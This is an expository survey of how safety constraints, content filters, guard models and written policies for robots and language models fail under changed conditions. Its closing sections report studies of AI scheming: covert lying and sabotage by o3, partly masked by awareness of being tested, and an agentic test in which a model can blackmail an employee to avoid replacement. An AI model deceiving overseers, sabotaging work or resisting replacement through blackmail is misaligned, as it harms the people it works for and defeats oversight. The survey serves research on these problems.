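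The right default depends on those costs, not on which answer is more often correct. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, an earlier paper on the pneumonia problem, notes that the most accurate model may not have the recall a medical task requires. Cooper and colleagues varied the cost of wrongly predicting survival from 1 to 80 times the cost of wrongly predicting death. At a ratio of 80, predicting survival makes sense only if the chance of death is below 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. As the ratio rose, the rule learner predicted survival for fewer patients and made fewer errors among them.

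If a program deletes unknown words by default, gaps in its word list cause unnecessary deletions rather than leaks. If 10,000 words of notes contain 200 names, a program that deletes only listed names and lacks 30% of them leaves 60 names in the text. A program that deletes every word not on a list of harmless words would delete all 200 names and 294 harmless words, if its list contains none of the names and lacks 3% of the other 9,800 words. Its precision is 40%, but a new hospital's unfamiliar names would cause no leaks. Names such as "White" complicate this because they belong on both lists.

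Trained classifiers also have a default, although it is harder to see. With the weights in the earlier table, the classifier marks a term as present when none of the listed facts is true. Developers can make a classifier more cautious by moving the threshold or by sending cases with scores near it to a person. But unfamiliar text usually still triggers some features, and a misleading one can push the score far from the threshold. The classifier then gives a confident wrong answer that nobody reviews.

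Rule lists have the same weakness when a bad rule matches. The pneumonia program's cautious default applied only when its rules did not settle a patient's case. A patient with asthma matched the asthma rule, which counted as a vote for survival.

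## Experiments with safety constraints for robots and simulated agents

A constraint on a robot limits its actions, so if the constraint misses a case, the robot may drop a jar or move its arm too far before anyone can correct it. Robot researchers have an advantage over hospitals because they can deliberately change a simulated environment, keep the requirement the same and count the violations.

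### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

People find it hard to write down everything a robot must avoid. Someone who asks a household robot to make toast is unlikely to add that it shouldn't break the plates. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer such unstated limits from recordings of an expert who does the task safely. They assume that the task's reward, a score for how well the job gets done, is known. If another way of doing the task would have earned more reward and the expert never used it, it was probably forbidden. The method has three steps:

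1. Start with a guess at the constraint, a function that assigns a cost to each action in each situation.
2. Train a policy, the program that picks the robot's actions, to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost no higher than the expert's. In practice the policy maximizes reward − λ × cost, and λ rises whenever the policy exceeds the limit.
3. Compare the policy with the expert, raise the cost of whatever the policy does and the expert avoids, and return to step 2.

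Many different constraints fit the same recordings of an expert, including one that forbids everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. When their method learned from recordings of a single task, it inferred walls that did not exist and that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It roughly recovered the real maze when it learned from recordings of all ten tasks together.

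Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues calculate that it would require as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, which is 100 for a robot with four moves on a five-by-five grid. They also prove a weaker guarantee that, with enough tasks, a learned constraint works on average for new tasks drawn from the same source. Like a score on test data from the training source, this guarantee no longer applies when the source changes.

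When the researchers specified that the constraint depended only on speed, the method found the speed limit of 0.75 almost exactly. It only had to find the number, because they had already chosen the quantity to limit.

### Readable rules learned on one task

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) learned constraints that a person can read, unlike the neural network constraint in the maze. Their program records measurements such as speed, acceleration and distance from hazards throughout the demonstrations, then fits boxes around the recorded values. Anything outside the boxes counts as a violation.

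In the simplest example, the expert crosses a square from the bottom left to the top right by going along the bottom and then up. The program first forbids everything off that path. It then drops the rules that a robot in training rarely breaks, because entering those areas would not earn it more reward. The one remaining rule forbids the robot from being above 0.3 in height while its horizontal position is between 0.1 and 0.7.

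The researchers then tested whether such rules transfer. A simulated robot had to avoid hazards while either reaching a goal or pushing a box to a goal. In this table, cost measures violations of the true constraint, which the researchers knew.

| Rules learned from | Robot's task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing a box | Reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
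| Pushing a box | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Reaching a goal | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Rules learned from experts reaching a goal were too lax for pushing a box and doubled the safety cost. When rules learned from box-pushing were applied to reaching a goal, they cut the safety cost by 84% but were so strict that the robot earned almost no reward. The requirement to stay out of hazards was the same in both tasks, and only the experts' behaviour differed. The box-pushing experts were poor at their task and moved within a narrow range, which may have made the rules stricter than necessary.

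Rules carried over better between two robots doing the same task, but more so in one direction than the other. Using rules from a wheeled robot, the simpler robot earned a reward of 12.2, compared with its usual 13.9. When the wheeled robot used the simpler robot's rules, its reward fell from 15.1 to 4.9.

Reading the rules can reveal some of these problems in advance. Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of drivers on German highways. Simulated cars trained with these rules left the road and collided less often than cars trained with a hand-designed reward. But one rule forbids driving below 20.67 metres per second (about 74 km/h), so a car that slowed for a traffic jam would break it. Another pushes the car towards the left lane, which the researchers doubt is desirable.

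### A hand-coded and a learned constraint after a new hazard

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) compares a hand-coded constraint with a learned one before and after a distribution shift. An agent had to reach the opposite corner of a five-by-five grid that was described to it in text. The grid had one dangerous cell, and the researchers added a second after 100 rounds of training.

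The hand-coded constraint gives any move into a dangerous cell a violation probability of 0.99 and every other move 0.01. The learned constraint estimates these probabilities from safe and unsafe example routes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses half the violation probability on each move. The researchers ran every version ten times, first with a simple agent that stores its choices in a table and then with DistilBERT, a small language model. A safe success means reaching the goal without entering a dangerous cell.

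| Agent | Constraint | Violations per episode, before | Violations per episode, after | Safe successes, before | Safe successes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 1.76 | 2.59 | 16% | 19% |
| Simple | Hand-coded | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21% | 21% |
| Simple | Learned | 0.83 | 1.52 | 21% | 23% |
| DistilBERT | None | 1.34 | 2.18 | 30% | 29% |
| DistilBERT | Hand-coded | 0.08 | 0.04 | 90% | 90% |
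| DistilBERT | Learned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20% | 20% |

The researchers updated the hand-coded constraint when they added the second dangerous cell, and they retrained the learned constraint on new example routes that took the cell into account. The "after" columns therefore compare two updated systems. Without the update, the hand-coded constraint would have treated the new cell as safe. The experiment can't show which constraint copes better with a hazard that nobody has noticed, because both updates depended on someone knowing where the new cell was.

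The simple agent committed fewer violations with the learned constraint, but after the shift the difference was 0.34 per episode, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.93. With ten runs each, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The hand-coded constraint was perfectly accurate but still allowed more than one violation per episode, because it only penalized the agent for entering a dangerous cell, and the penalty was about half the reward for reaching the goal. Chua and colleagues attribute the increase in violations after the shift to the harder route and their simplified training method.

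With DistilBERT, the learned constraint eliminated violations, but the agent reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes, against 90% with the hand-coded constraint. An agent can avoid violations by staying away from the goal, so the violation count alone is not enough to judge a constraint. The hand-coded constraint looks far better here, although it allowed a few violations per hundred episodes.

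### Safe examples or an enforced limit

A program can make it impossible for a robot to break a limit, rather than penalizing it for doing so. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a robot trained only on safe examples would stay within the limits without such a program. They used two large neural networks, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a two-armed robot.

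The researchers took the limits from the training demonstrations. For each of the robot's 12 arm joints, they recorded the smallest and largest angle and the largest change from one step to the next. Every demonstration was therefore within the limits by design. They then trained the networks on the demonstrations and tested them in simulation under the same conditions, with no deliberate shift. These are the shares of steps within the limits, averaged over four tasks:

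| Network | Angle limits only | Angle and speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 51% | 48% |
| Fast-WAM | 23% | 20% |

With angle limits only, the share of steps that failed ranged from 6% for Fast-WAM when placing a shoe to 84% for π0.5 when lifting a pot. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because a step fails if a single joint exceeds its limit by any amount, and the limits are only the most extreme angles in the demonstrations. They do show that training on safe examples doesn't teach a network where the limits are.

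ActSafeGuard enforces the limits while the network plans a movement. The network builds each plan in a series of small updates, starting from random values inside the limits. Before each update, the program calculates how much of it fits. If a joint is at 0.8, its limit is 1.0 and the update would add 0.5, only 40% of the change fits, so the program shortens the whole update to 40%. This guarantees that the finished plan is within the limits, and every step was in every test.

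Enforcing limits can lower a robot's success rate. Fast-WAM completed 83% of its tasks without limits, but only about 76% when the researchers moved each forbidden value to the nearest allowed one while the plan was being generated. Its success at placing a cup fell from 98% to about 80%. ActSafeGuard also enforces the limits during training, so the network learns to plan with them, and Fast-WAM's success rate stayed at 82% to 83%. π0.5's success rate fell by at most half a percentage point under any of the methods.

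How a limit enters training can greatly affect performance. In one version, the researchers kept the limits but stopped the network from learning how the shortening of each step depended on its own proposals. Success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, but every step stayed within the limits, so a safety score alone would not have shown the drop.

Hard limits also block safe actions if their numbers come from the wrong task. In the demonstrations for lifting a pot, the first joint never goes below −0.331 radians, but in those for hanging a mug it reaches −1.088. Using the pot limits for hanging a mug would therefore block movements that the mug demonstrations showed to be safe. Applying box-pushing rules to a robot that only has to reach a goal causes the same problem.

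A limit can be too loose for the same reason. In the shoe task, the speed limit for one joint allows 3.982 radians, about 228 degrees, in a single step. In the other three tasks, that joint's limit is between 0.013 and 0.146 radians, so a glitch in one recording probably caused the high value. Anyone who reads the list of limits can spot the odd value and correct it.

Once the numbers are right, such a limit works unchanged in new surroundings, because a robot measures its joint angles the same way in a kitchen and in a laboratory, whatever the lighting or the wording of the instruction. In the terms used for clinical notes, the detector compares a sensor reading with the limit, but most hazards are harder to measure.

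### The same written rules in changed surroundings

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote rules for 200 simulated household tasks and kept them fixed while the surroundings changed. In one task, a jar of beans must stay on the table until it is closed, and must not tip over or fall. The researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and a program checks them against the exact positions of objects in the simulator.

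The program records violations but never stops the robot, so the results show how learned policies behave without enforcement. The researchers trained several policies on 40 demonstrations per task, all of which had passed the same check. They then changed one thing at a time: the colour of the target object, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects, or the room in the background. The table gives the percentage of 600 runs under each condition for two of the policies, π0.5 and its predecessor π0.

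| Condition | π0.5: task done safely | π0.5: broke a rule | π0: task done safely | π0: broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.8 | 17.5 | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| New colour | 23.7 | 19.5 | 26.5 | 22.3 |
| New wording | 26.5 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 24.3 |
| New position | 26.3 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 26.8 |
| New room | 21.8 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 24.3 |

The changes lowered the robots' rate of safe completions by up to 8 points but raised violations by at most 4 points, so most of the loss came from robots failing at the task. Some drops were sharper than these averages. After the researchers moved the objects in the jar tasks, π0.5 went from 21 safe completions in 78 runs to none, and π0 from 11 to none. The policies were also sensitive to different changes. SmolVLA, a smaller model, lost nearly all its safe completions when only the instruction's wording changed.

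A low violation rate can again mean that the robot did nothing. Before any training on these tasks, the policies avoided violations in 78% to 83% of runs, but in half to four fifths of those safe runs they never touched an object. Peng and colleagues therefore also measure safety in just the runs where the robot made contact. Training raised π0.5's safety rate in those runs from 46% to 79%. The trained policies still broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs.

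The researchers also tried adding the rules to the instruction, in plain English or in logic, and retraining the policies with them. On the jar tasks, plain English raised the share of contact runs without a violation by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three policies tested. On the stacking tasks, it lowered the share by 7 to 8 points for two policies and raised it by 2 for the third. As with the prompts for clinical notes, the effect of a written rule became clear only through testing.

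The rules did not transfer fully to a real robot arm either. Their wording still applied, but the checking program needs exact positions that only a simulator provides, so a human operator judged the violations. Across 12 matched settings, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.88 for safe completion but 0.09 for violations, so the simulator's violation rate did not predict the real one.

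### Changing the rule while the robot runs

A robot can use camera images instead of exact positions if it has a network trained to interpret them. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned safety filter that overrides a robot's action when the action would lead to a forbidden outcome. The user specifies the outcome with a picture, for example of sweets lying in a part of the table that should stay clear.

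In a driving simulation, a filter that received the car's exact position kept the car out of the forbidden area from 247 of 250 safe starting points. A filter that worked from images did so from 231. Relying on images thus raised failures from 3 to 19, although both filters had the same requirement.

The picture makes the requirement easy to change. Three ordinary filters for a real robot, each trained for one forbidden region of a table, all failed to recognize a new region between two of those as unsafe. AnySafe recognized it once it had a picture of the region. However, the method assumes that the picture resembles its training images, which limits how far a user can change the requirement.

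### Choosing which of 93 rules applies

Another problem with longer lists of written rules is that most of the rules have nothing to do with the task at hand. A rule about liquids near electronics matters only if both are present. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning with an Explicit Constraint Space*, keep 93 safety rules in plain text and train a small model to pick the relevant ones. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, first describes the scene in words. The small model then scores each rule for that scene and task, and every rule that scores above zero goes to the program that plans the robot's movements.

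The researchers trained the model on 50 scenes and tested it on 50 new ones, with three tasks per scene. They compared it with a search that returns the same number of rules, choosing those whose wording is most similar to the task and scene.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Trained model | 37.5% | 40.2% | 2.7% |

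The trained model was better, but it missed more than 60% of the rules that applied and found exactly the right set in 4 of 150 cases. Every missed rule was on the list, so reading the list would not have revealed the misses.

A plan can be safe even when the selector misses a rule, because the planner also takes the scene as input and may avoid a hazard without a rule for it. In a separate test, an untrained selector found none of the right rules in the first ten scenes, but human reviewers still judged three of the ten plans safe and complete. The selector then learned from corrections after every ten scenes. The next four groups had four, two, two and five safe and complete plans, which is too erratic to show a trend.

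The system has a second model check each plan before the robot acts. Depending on the second model's size, its verdict was right in 90% to 98% of 390 test cases from unfamiliar scenes. These accuracy figures don't separate unsafe plans it approved from safe plans it rejected, which have very different consequences. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one in only 35% to 67% of cases. After three rejected plans, the robot asks a person for help.

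The inspector can also propose rules that are missing from the list. Another language model reviews each proposal, and the system adds the rules that model approves. The list remains readable as it grows, but the robot can start using a new rule before any person has read it.

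## Content filters and written policies for language models

Whether a sentence is abusive depends on the language, the speaker and the subject. Companies that offer language models filter users' messages, the models' answers or the training data, and they train the models to refuse some requests and avoid some actions. Some users try to defeat these limits. The limits can also fail without an attack, when text involves a language, dialect, topic or group of users that the developers did not plan for.

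The common designs differ in how much a person can read:

| Design | What a person can read and edit | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The whole detector | Nothing |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples | The instructions to the people who label the examples | The whole detector |
| Model that reads a written policy at the time of use | The policy | How the model applies the policy |
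| Model trained on written principles | The document used in training | What the model retains of the document and how it applies it |

### A word list applied to the web

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of web pages used to train language models such as T5. Its makers started from a 2019 snapshot of the web and, among other steps, deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this filter to find out what it had removed.

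The list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were therefore about three times as long as the ones that stayed, as one would expect from a rule that deletes a whole page for a single word. A sexual word usually shows what a three-word search suggestion is about, but it may not show what a long article on health is about.

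The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In samples of the deleted pages, the researchers judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive.

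The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These dialect labels are rough because they come from a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets rather than on web pages. The figures also don't show how many of the deleted pages in each dialect were harmless. African American English made up only 0.07% of the remaining pages, but its share can't have been much more than 0.1% before filtering, given the removal rate, so the list worsened an existing shortage.

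### For and against fixed word lists

The C4 study is good evidence that outsiders can audit a word list. The list and the filtering scripts were public, so people who had not built the corpus could rerun the process without the word-list filter and count what it had removed. Editing the list is quick, and the effect is as predictable as with NegEx's cue list. Undoing the filter took no labelling or retraining, although running the scripts on the whole corpus costs thousands of dollars.

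But the list's effect on African American English became visible only when Dodge and colleagues ran it on real pages. Reading the list would not have revealed the problem, because no entry refers to dialect, just as a name list doesn't show which groups it leaves out.

Editing the list can't fix every error either. It includes a slur that listeners find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does. A word list can't take the speaker into account, so it either deletes ordinary speech that uses the word or lets abuse through. It also passes hateful text that relies on innuendo and contains none of the listed words. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists to build web datasets.

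### Guard models in unfamiliar languages

Most companies now filter conversations with guard models, which are classifiers that label a message or an answer as safe or unsafe. Because these models learn from labelled examples, they can in principle use context to tell a slur from a medical term, but they can also learn the prejudices in the labels. A 2019 study led by Maarten Sap found that people had labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets in several widely used collections, and that classifiers trained on these collections did the same. The dialect problem therefore affected both word lists and classifiers, but developers couldn't fix the classifiers by deleting a word and had to change the labels and train them again.

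Today's guard models are far larger, and tests since 2025 have mostly been about languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a guard can score well in English and much worse elsewhere because its training never covered the boundary between safe and unsafe text in other languages. For example, a non-Latin script alone can raise the "unsafe" score, so the filter blocks harmless questions. A clinical classifier makes the same type of error when it treats a section heading as a sign of negation. HaloGuard's developers designed its training data to break the link between script and label. They also measured wrongly blocked and wrongly passed messages separately, on about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages.

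Other developers report that guards transfer well to new languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained versions of one model on between 2 and 12 languages and tested them all on 20. Scores were comparable for languages included in training and those left out, and the developers settled on a version trained on nine. *CREST* (2025) reports that its smaller model's average F1 on unfamiliar languages with little available text closely matched its average on the training languages.

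These results are more consistent than they appear. The guards that transferred well had been trained on several languages, and the *CultureGuard* experiment suggests that this variety produced the transfer. Similarly, in the clinical results on names, a model retrained on names from many origins also caught names from an origin absent from its training data.

A new language often brings a new culture, in which different things may count as harmful. *SEA-Guard* (2026) tested guard models on cultural content from Southeast Asia. Models trained on translated examples did worse than models trained on examples made for the region. The largest version of SEA-Guard averaged 80.0 on prompts, against 65.2 for X-Guard, another multilingual model, and 59.8 for Microsoft's commercial filter. Its scores in the region's languages were within a point of one another, but they were only about 60 on two of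 the four parts of the test. A model can therefore perform about equally well across languages and still misjudge what their speakers find dangerous or insulting.

### Models that read a policy

A guard model's definition of "unsafe" is fixed in training, so an operator who wants a different one needs new labels. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that don't need new labels when the definition changes. The operator writes a policy in plain language, and the model takes it as input with each item and classifies whether the item violates it. People can read the policy, and edits to it take effect immediately. The model that applies the policy is still learned, as it was when researchers used prompts to extract facts from clinical notes.

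OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends having a model apply a written policy for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where explaining a label matters more than producing it quickly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the 120b model got every label right for only 46.3% of items when it had to apply several policies at once. GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger general model at the time, scored 43.2%, and the 120b model scored 32.5% before its policy training. But OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

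Checking every message against a written policy is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which messages its policy-reading model examines. If a classifier misses a harmful message, the larger model never checks it against the policy, and editing the policy will not help. In the social determinants study, hand-written search patterns chose the text for a learned model, so the model could not classify anything the patterns missed.

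An auditor can also read the reasoning the model writes out, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't match the policy the model was asked to apply. The company has not published tests of how well the models classify in different languages; its multilingual test covered general knowledge questions.

### When the policy changes

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on unfamiliar policies. They generated 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot in ten domains, such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity, and wrote three policies for each. The models had to list exactly which rules the chatbot had broken.

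The first policy has about 16 rules that a reader can check one by one. The second has about 29, because it adds exceptions and conditions. In a privacy example, the chatbot must say that its guidance is not legal advice. If the user is under pressure from a deadline, an exception replaces that rule, and the chatbot must instead tell the user to stop work until a lawyer has cleared it. The third policy keeps this structure but expresses it in an invented framework with its own terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. This table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model found exactly the right set of rules:

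| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

One mistake among 16 to 33 rules fails the whole conversation. If GPT-5.5's mistakes were independent, its whole-policy scores would mean it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly at the first two levels and 94% at the third. Much of its decline therefore comes from longer policies. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b drops from 94% to 87% and then 83%. A program that never reported a violation would judge 79% of the rules correctly at the third level, so gpt-oss-safeguard-120b added very little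 there.

Most of the smaller model's loss at the second level disappeared when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the related exceptions. Operators can split up a policy this way without training the model. The method didn't solve the third level for either model, but that level is a deliberately extreme test, since real organizations seldom rename every concept in a policy. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and checked the labels, and experts reviewed a sample. Companies have since released stronger models than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

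The errors resemble those of much simpler systems. On separate rules, a common mistake was matching a keyword in the conversation without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim it had only quoted or denied. NegEx was designed to handle the negated cases. A model that reads whole sentences makes these errors less often than a word list does, but it still makes them.

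### Teaching the policy in training

A developer can also use the written policy to train the model that talks to users, so that it needs no separate filter. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) was the first statement of a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Earlier methods used written principles only to produce labels or scores, so the model had to work out the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment has four steps:

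1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant rules in front of each test request, record the model's reasoning and answer, then delete the rules from the record.
3. Train the model on these records, so that it learns to recall the rules in its own reasoning.
4. Have a second model, which can see the rules, score new answers, and train the first model towards higher scores.

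OpenAI reported that its o1 model generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety problems. It compared o1 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which differed from o1 in many ways besides the written rules, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the rules.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI later tried the method on covert behaviour such as lying and sabotage. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming* reports that they trained against only one type of covert behaviour, and that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 across 26 test situations fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Part of the drop probably came from the model recognising that it was being tested, which its reasoning mentioned in 2.3% of cases before training and 4.5% after. The experiment did not include a model trained on examples alone.

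### Rules and examples compared

Three studies from 2026 do make that comparison, or come close to it. All use versions of the same test, in which a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own with tools such as email. The model learns from its emails that it will be replaced and can prevent this by, for instance, blackmailing an employee. Two of the studies trained only on short conversations, so the format of the test was unfamiliar to their models. The study of Anthropic's Claude also used training scenarios that closely resembled the test.

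Examples alone may not determine how a model behaves on new subjects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations, which expressed a liking for some cheeses over others. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed such preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one the model extended to new subjects.

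They then used the same approach for safety, with documents about a written specification followed by examples of good behaviour. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own training problems from a specification and grade its own answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared examples of Claude behaving well with examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons. The table gives the percentage of runs with harmful actions. Figures are comparable only within a row.

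| Study and model | Before | Curated or plain examples | Deliberative alignment | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | – | 48 | 5 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 54 | – | 14 | 7 |
| *SIGMA*, Qwen3.6-27B | 79.1 | 27.2 | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 15 | – | 3 |

Each study found its own method best, which is common when researchers also build the baselines. Some comparisons are also unequal. The SIGMA experiment compared about 1,900 curated examples that already contained reasoning with SIGMA training on problems drawn from more than 14,000 prompts. The cleanest result is in the last row. Training Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do harm in situations very like the test gave a rate of 15%, and similar transcripts with better reasons reduced the rate to 3%.

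Written principles may help partly by reducing the number of examples a model needs. Li and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a given result if the model had read the documents first. But with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did equally well without the documents, with close to zero harmful actions. A developer with plenty of good examples might gain little from adding the documents, at least on a test where near-perfect scores are this easy to reach.

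Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, found little benefit from detailed rules in smaller models. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests and scored how much help the models then gave with other harmful requests, from 0 to 100:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 7.02 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 0.87 | 2.12 |
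| Reasoning from a short rule and example cases | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Flat refusals | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Detailed rules helped one model and slightly hurt the other. The differences for Llama are tiny because it was already refusing nearly everything. Flat refusals look perfect on this measure, but they also made the models refuse many harmless requests. Example cases reduced helpfulness less than detailed rules did. When the researchers put the detailed rules in the prompt instead, every model became less helpful. They suspect that long rules draw a model's attention to alarming words, as in a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. If so, a model following a legible policy can make the same mistake as a word list.

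### What the document can and cannot settle

Developers disagree about whether a written policy should list rules or explain values. Li and colleagues started from five bare rules and either added reasons or split the rules into more detailed ones, keeping the two versions the same length. Both versions reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons worked better against one failure, in which the model cited a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. In the *SIGMA* experiments, the two kinds of policy worked about equally well overall. Keeping only the titles of the principles worked less well, so the detail matters in either form.

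In the same experiments, a document that covered only safety reduced misbehaviour the most, but it also lowered the model's score on harmless agent tasks from 76.6 to 66.8.

Readers can't tell from a written specification how well a model has been trained to follow it. Using the same specification, the SIGMA researchers got misbehaviour rates between 3.8% and 25.1%, depending on the training method. Rewarding the model only for adherence to the specification raised its score for carrying out harmful requests from 22.6 to 26.7, above the untrained model's score. Switching off the reasoning step in their best model raised its misbehaviour rate from 3.8% to 38.4%, with the specification unchanged.

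Edits to a policy that a model learned in training also have no effect until the next round of training, just as the small de-identification model at Stanford ignored changes to its labelling instructions. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) therefore argues that memorizing a fixed specification is too inflexible when rules differ between applications and change over time, and it has the model reason over a short policy supplied with the request instead. This brings back the problem of applying an unfamiliar policy correctly, so operators must choose between slow updates and a model with less practice applying the policy.

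Training on scenarios too close to the test can also mislead developers. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling the blackmail test lowered the rate of blackmail but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. They then trained on conversations in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling it, and produced the model with the best overall audit score. Most of the gain depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the written principles. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%.
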